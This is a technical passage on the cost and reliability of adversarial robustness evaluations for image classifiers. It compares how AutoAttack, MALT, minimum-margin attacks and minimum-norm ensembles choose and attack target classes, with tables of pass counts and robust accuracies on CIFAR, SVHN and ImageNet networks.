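For a ten-class model, 200 images require 1,800 attacks for each choice of start. The audit gives a hit rate, which is the share of images for which the estimated class is the nearest one. The recorded places show how often the nearest class is among the first two, three or nine, which matters when attacking several classes per image. The excess measures how much larger a change the attack on the estimated class needed than the smallest change found, so an excess of 0.6 means the change was 60% larger.

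If the hit rate is 80% on 200 images, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.028,$$

or 2.8 percentage points. The true rate is then probably between about 74% and 86%. Halving the error takes four times as many images.

The same attacks can score the runner-up class, since exhaustive search has already attacked it. Suppose that, out of 200 images, the estimate is right on 160 and the runner-up is right on 142. On 30 of these images only the estimate is right, and on 12 only the runner-up is. The difference is 9 points, with a standard error of 3.2 points when calculated from the 42 images on which the two disagree, but 4.3 points if the two rates are treated as coming from separate samples. Two methods should therefore be compared on the same images.

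### Why the excess matters more than the hit rate

The hit rate counts all misses equally. Suppose the true distances for an image are 0.500 to the fox boundary and 0.505 to the dog boundary. Choosing dog counts as a miss, but attacking it gives a change only 1% larger than necessary. Such near-ties are probably common in models with many classes, where several boundaries may lie at similar distances. The hit rate can then be low even though the misses barely increase the size of the change.

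Two made-up models show how misleading the hit rate can be. The last column assumes that the distances to the nearest boundary are spread evenly between zero and twice the budget of a fixed-budget attack:

| Model | Hit rate | Excess on each miss | Average excess | Robust accuracy too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.25 points |
| 2 | 95% | 60% | 3% | 0.9 points |

The estimate is wrong ten times as often on the first model, but it distorts both measurements less there. For a fixed-budget evaluation, one can compute the last column directly from the audit by counting the images where `best[n]` is within the budget and `reach[e]` is outside it.

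The average excess can hide a few very bad misses, so it helps to report the median and the 90th percentile as well. If the attack on the estimated class finds no adversarial example, the excess has no finite value, so these images need a separate count.

Some of the measured excess is noise from the attack. Repeating the whole search with only the random starts changed shows how much the distances vary. If they typically differ by 2% between runs, an excess of 1% is not evidence of an error in the estimate, and any class within 2% of the smallest distance can reasonably count as a hit.

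Even a large excess can come from a failed attack rather than a wrong estimate. In the example with the low point, the linearised distances are 0.5 to A and 0.9 to B, so the estimate is A, which is correct. If the attack on A gets stuck, the audit still records a miss. A second attack of a different kind can uncover such errors, and Marro and Lombardi found that the choice of attacks in a pool mattered more than their number. The second attack has to run on the whole sample. Running it only on the misses would turn some of them into hits but leave wrong hits uncorrected, which would make the hit rate too high.

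The estimate and the reference can also fail together, because both use the model's gradients. If those gradients are misleading, the two may agree on the wrong class and produce a high hit rate. A simple test is to run Square Attack, which uses no gradients, on each image with a budget slightly below the smallest distance found for that image. If the attack succeeds on more than a few images, the exhaustive search is too weak to serve as a reference for that model.

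## Deciding how many classes to rank and attack

Exhaustive search is affordable on a sample of 200 images, but a full evaluation usually covers thousands. For routine use, someone has to decide how many wrong classes to rank by linearised distance and how many of them to attack. Ranking a class takes one backward pass, while a targeted attack of 100 steps takes 200 passes. Ranking $c$ classes and attacking $a$ of them therefore takes about

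$$c + 200a$$

passes per image, plus one forward pass for the logits. Attacking one more class costs as much as ranking 200 more.

### Passes with ten, a hundred and a thousand classes

| Classes | Attack every wrong class | Rank every wrong class, attack nine | Attack the nine most confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,800 | 1,809 | 1,800 |
| 100 | 19,800 | 1,899 | 1,800 |
| 1,000 | 199,800 | 2,799 | 1,800 |

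These are maximums for a fixed-budget attack, because it can stop as soon as one target works. On a robust model, however, it fails on every target for most images and so uses all the passes. A minimum-norm attack always needs the full number, since a success against one class doesn't rule out a smaller change towards another. Attacking every wrong class on 5,000 ImageNet images would take up to a billion passes.

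AutoAttack limits computation by aiming its targeted attacks at only the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. That covers every wrong class when there are ten classes, but it leaves out 90 when there are 100 and 990 when there are 1,000, including the 18th- and 52nd-ranked classes that fooled the model in the two photographs described earlier.

### Where AutoAttack spends its passes

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order, and each one works only on the images that the earlier ones failed to fool. Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More?*, switched its parts on and off on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table combines their results for two networks, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, with the pass counts that Melamed and colleagues give for each part:

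| Part of AutoAttack, in order | Most passes per image | Images fooled so far, robust network | Images fooled so far, network that obscures its gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, untargeted, cross-entropy loss | 200 | 28.6% | 64.3% |
| Auto-PGD, nine targets | 1,800 | 32.2% | 75.6% |
| FAB, nine targets | 2,727 | 32.2% | 75.6% |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 32.2% | 86.5% |

The maximum is 9,727 passes per image. On the robust network, the average was 6,683. FAB and Square Attack used 78% of those passes but fooled no additional images. On two other robust networks, they fooled at most two additional images in 1,000.

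The network in the last column differs because its defence makes gradients uninformative. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, added almost 11 percentage points there. So it is safe to drop the last two attacks only if separate evidence shows that the gradients are informative.

### Three or five targets chosen by confidence

Attacking fewer than nine target classes reduces computation further. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) rank the wrong classes by the model's confidence on the unmodified image, attack the top three or five in that order, and stop at the first success. Each targeted attack takes up to 20 steps, uses Auto-PGD's automatic step sizes and directly reduces the gap to its target.

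To see how many successful attacks the shortlist misses, they also attacked every wrong class and compared the counts. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers with ten classes, one per digit.

| Images | Wrong classes | Successes kept with 3 targets | Successes kept with 5 targets | Time with 3 targets | Time with 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 99.13% | 99.78% | 33.58% | 55.72% |
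| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 99.49% | 99.82% | 3.11% | 5.07% |
| SVHN | 9 | 98.78% | 99.67% | 33.33% | 55.49% |

Success rates understate the loss from using a shortlist. Gao and colleagues appear to count every image that the model gets wrong as a success, including those it got wrong before the attack, and these count whichever classes are on the shortlist. Robust accuracy is a better guide. In a version with a fixed step size, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 48.23% with three targets and 47.81% with nine. The difference is 42 images in 10,000, which is six times the largest improvement that MALT later made on AutoAttack.

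Much of this loss comes from ranking the classes badly. Gao and colleagues also tried ranking them by confidence on an image that they had already attacked, and got these robust accuracies:

| Targets | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3 on the unmodified image | 48.23% | 52.45% | 23.92% |
| Top 3 after the fast gradient sign method | 48.05% | 52.07% | 23.63% |
| Top 3 after 20 steps of projected gradient descent | 47.92% | 51.97% | 23.57% |
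| Top 9 | 47.81% | 51.84% | 23.51% |

They call the improvement limited and recommend using the unmodified image, which needs no extra computation. I read the table differently in one respect, because the fast gradient sign method recovered 43% of the shortfall on CIFAR-10, 62% on SVHN and 71% on CIFAR-100 with only three passes, two to compute its gradient and one to get the new order.

With only three attacks available, the choice of which three classes to target matters. Gao and colleagues did not try ranking classes by linearised distance.

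The number of targets also mattered more than the number of steps. On five CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their training, raising the number of targets from three to nine lowered robust accuracy by 0.48 to 1.41 points. Raising the steps per target from 20 to 100 lowered it by only another 0.09 to 0.14 points. The nine-target version presumably used 20 steps, since its name follows the same pattern as the 20-step versions. Nine targets at 20 steps take 360 passes, and the resulting robust accuracy was within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's on all five networks.

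The 1.41-point drop occurred on a network trained against a margin-loss attack. Such an attack mostly moves inputs toward whichever wrong class scores highest at the start, so the training may have left the network more vulnerable to attacks toward lower-ranked classes. If so, attacking only the few highest-scoring classes would be a particularly poor test of that network.

The paper's main result is that attacking three targets performs comparably, in 3% of the time, to a weaker version of AutoAttack that uses untargeted forms of Auto-PGD and FAB. Compared with the standard version, which attacks nine targets, the three-target attack left robust accuracy higher by 0.57 points on CIFAR-10, 0.45 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.79 points on SVHN. The variant with nine targets and 100 steps matched the standard version to within 0.07 points in four tests and took 18% to 27% of the time.

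### How MALT chooses nine classes

With 100 or more classes, nine targets no longer cover everything, and the ranking determines what the attack can find. MALT shortlists classes by confidence and then reorders the shortlist by linearised distance:

```
take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits
compute the linearised distance to each        # 100 backward passes

for each of the 9 nearest, nearest first:
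    run a 100-step targeted attack             # 200 passes
    if the model misclassifies the result:
        return it and stop
```

The targeted attack is the same Auto-PGD that AutoAttack uses. Its loss for a target $t$, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

$$-\frac{z_c - z_t}{z_{(1)} - \tfrac12\big(z_{(3)} + z_{(4)}\big)},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(3)}$ and $z_{(4)}$ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits at the current step. The numerator is the gap to the target. The denominator cancels any rescaling of the logits.

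MALT takes at most 1,900 passes, about a fifth of AutoAttack's 9,727. Melamed and colleagues compared the two on nine robust networks, with ℓ∞ budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The last column but one converts the difference in robust accuracy into images, out of 10,000 for CIFAR-100 and 5,000 for ImageNet:

| Network | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, MALT | Extra images fooled | Speed-up |
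|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 72.58% | 38.83% | 38.79% | 4 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.67% | 42.66% | 1 | 3.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 73.83% | 39.18% | 39.18% | 0 | 3.4 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 69.15% | 36.88% | 36.81% | 7 | 3.4 |
| ImageNet, Swin-L | 79.18% | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 78.20% | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 | 5.2 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L+ | 77.02% | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 | 4.9 |
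| ImageNet, Swin-B | 76.22% | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B+ | 76.00% | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 | 5.0 |

The speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because the attacks succeed more often there, and AutoAttack skips its slowest parts once an attack on an image succeeds. MALT also ranks 100 classes for every image before it attacks any of them, so when the first attack succeeds, MALT takes about 300 passes, compared with about 200 for AutoAttack.

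There is reason for some caution about the extra images on CIFAR-100, because the comparison favours MALT. Auto-PGD starts from a random point, so its results vary a little from run to run. Melamed and colleagues ran MALT five times on each CIFAR-100 network and kept the best result, but they took AutoAttack's figures from the website of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. However, they state that they counted as gains only images misclassified into a class outside the network's nine most confident. For the network with the largest gain, their appendix shows seven such images, which account for the whole difference.

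Ranking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 took 900 more backward passes but left Swin-L's robust accuracy unchanged at 59.84%. The useful targets for this network were probably all among its 100 most confident classes. Ranking fewer than 100 would save little, because ranking takes only 5% of MALT's passes.

### Separating the speed from the better targets

MALT differs from AutoAttack in two ways: it drops three of the four attacks, and it chooses different targets for the one it keeps. Comparing the two methods directly can't show which change did what. The final version of the MALT paper includes the missing comparison for Swin-L, the same targeted attack on the nine most confident classes:

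| Attack on Swin-L | Most passes per image | Robust accuracy | Images still correct, of 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 9,727 | 59.90% | 2,995 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, nine most confident classes | 1,800 | 59.94% | 2,997 |
| Auto-PGD with DLR, MALT's nine classes | 1,900 | 59.84% | 2,992 |
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, MALT's nine classes | 1,900 | 60.52% | 3,026 |
| FAB, MALT's nine classes | 2,827 | 60.64% | 3,032 |

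Dropping the other three attacks cut the maximum from 9,727 passes to 1,800, and the attack succeeded on two fewer images. Choosing the targets by linearised distance then added 100 passes and five successes, for a net gain of three images. The speedup therefore comes from running fewer attacks. The choice of attack affected success far more than the choice of targets did. Replacing the DLR loss with cross-entropy led to 34 fewer successes, and replacing Auto-PGD with FAB led to 40 fewer.

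No later study appears to have tested MALT by name, but *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) tested AutoAttack's targeted part alone on two of the same CIFAR-100 networks. It obtained robust accuracies of 38.81% and 42.70%, against MALT's 38.79% and 42.66%. These differences of two and four images are about the size of the random variation. Adding an untargeted attack can't raise robust accuracy if the targeted results stay fixed, yet robust accuracy on the first network ranged from 38.76% to 38.84% depending on which untargeted attack was added.

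Their own proposal is an untargeted attack with a better starting point. It begins with a cross-entropy gradient, spends a few steps pushing the image away from the class that currently ranks tenth, and then follows an untargeted DLR loss. On those two networks it left robust accuracy at 38.94% and 42.88%, within 0.2 points of the targeted attack, in about a sixth of the time. It came within 0.12 points on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, but fell 0.70 points short on SVHN. A single run with a good starting point can evidently find most of the adversarial examples that an attack on nine target classes finds, though not on every dataset.

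When an attack can try nine targets, a better ranking improves the result by at most about a tenth of a percentage point in these tests. The gain should be larger with fewer targets. Melamed and colleagues plotted which target in the list produced each success, and the successes were more concentrated on the first target under MALT's ranking than under the ranking by confidence. They did not report robust accuracy for lists of one or three targets, which would be the most informative test of the method.

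### Targets in minimum-norm ensembles

The choice of target presumably matters more to minimum-norm attacks than to fixed-budget ones. Scionis and colleagues used an automatic procedure to determine how much computation to give targeted runs. Their pool contained several minimum-norm attacks, each run untargeted, restarted from random points, or aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The procedure starts with an empty ensemble and repeatedly gives more passes to whichever run improves the ensemble most per added pass. It measures improvement over the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size, averaged over 17 networks.

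With 12,000 passes per image, the procedure divided them as follows:

| Measure of the change | First untargeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 |

With a budget of 4,000 passes, the procedure allocated none to targeted runs for any norm. With 8,000, it allocated 2,800 to targeted runs for ℓ0 and 2,200 for ℓ2, but none for ℓ1 or ℓ∞, where new starting points helped more.

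This is weaker evidence against choosing targets carefully than it looks. The targets were ranked by confidence, and no class could receive more passes than the class ranked above it. If the most useful class ranked sixth, the procedure could attack it only by also attacking the five above it. A ranking by linearised distance might have put that class first and made targeting more efficient. Random restarts can also reach different classes without targeting them. And 12 of the 17 networks were for CIFAR-10, where nine targets include every wrong class, so the results provide little evidence about datasets with many classes.

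The targeted runs also do not explain how the ensembles compare with AutoAttack. On 13 networks not used to build the ensembles, the ℓ2 ensembles always matched or beat AutoAttack at its usual budget, even with 4,000 passes and no targeting. In ℓ∞, the 12,000-pass ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of the 13, and on average left robust accuracy 0.2 points higher than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack's heavy use of targets may be part of the reason, but the procedure also put the ensembles at a disadvantage by optimising them for the whole curve rather than that one budget.

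AutoAttack stops on an image once it has fooled the network, so its average number of passes per image in ℓ∞ ranged from 192 on the weakest of the 13 networks to 6,691 on the strongest. The ensembles use all their allotted passes on every image, but they also give a distance for each one.

### Choosing the two numbers

For a fixed-budget evaluation with ten classes, it is simplest to attack all nine wrong classes without ranking them by distance, because a perfect order would save very little. In the test by Melis and colleagues, the targeted attacks fooled 3.6% of the images on the robust network. Even if a better order moved the successful class from last place to first for all of those images, it would save 1,600 passes on each, or 58 per image on average across the test, out of 1,440 for the first two attacks.

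With 100 classes, ranking all 99 incorrect classes takes half as much computation as attacking one more class, so there is no reason to shortlist by confidence first. With 1,000 classes, the best-tested choice is to rank the 100 most confident incorrect classes and attack the nine nearest. Ranking the other 899 would take as much computation as attacking four and a half more classes.

Someone comparing two training methods that differ by three points can ignore the last tenth of a point and skip the ranking. But the Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B+ networks in the MALT table differ by only 0.04 points under AutoAttack, and a gap that small decides the order on a leaderboard. Ranking 100 classes adds about 5% to the computation for nine targets, which is small enough to justify ranking by default.

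If 1,900 passes per image are too many, the CIFAR-10 results of Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the number of steps before reducing the number of targets. Other savings are also common. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes an evaluation that leaves out FAB, cuts the steps from 100 to 40 and tests only a quarter of the images. Its robust accuracies were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. The sample may explain part of the difference, since a random 2,500 images give a standard error of about one point, but the difference is still several times larger than any gain from MALT's ranking.

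For a minimum-norm evaluation, an audit like the one described earlier should determine the number of targets. Suppose the nearest class ranks first for 80% of images, in the top three for 95% and in the top nine for 99%. Attacking three classes instead of nine saves two thirds of the passes but misses the nearest class for four more images in every hundred. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on the measured excess for those images. With only ten classes and a few hundred images, it is easier to attack all nine other classes.

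| Goal | Classes | Rank by linearised distance | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error within a budget | 10 | None | All 9 |
| Any error within a budget | 100 | All 99 | The 9 nearest |
| Any error within a budget | 1,000 | The 100 most confident | The 9 nearest |
| Smallest change | 10 | None | All 9 |
| Smallest change | 100 | All 99 | As many of the nearest as the audit supports |
| Smallest change | 1,000 | The 100 most confident, or all 999 in the audit | As many of the nearest as the audit supports |

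The choice of norm affects how to divide the passes as well as how to rank the classes. For a minimum-norm evaluation with many passes available, results from the ensembles of Scionis and colleagues suggest reserving about 40% of the passes for targeted runs in ℓ0 and ℓ2, and starting with random restarts in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. These proportions are a starting point for networks with many classes, since a better ranking could change them.

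None of these choices helps if the model's gradients are misleading, because the ranking and the attacks both depend on them. Running Square Attack on every surviving image would take 5,000 passes per image and cancel most of the reduction in compute. Running it on 200 survivors takes a million passes, about as many as MALT needs for 530 images, and would have identified the network on which the attack added 11 points.
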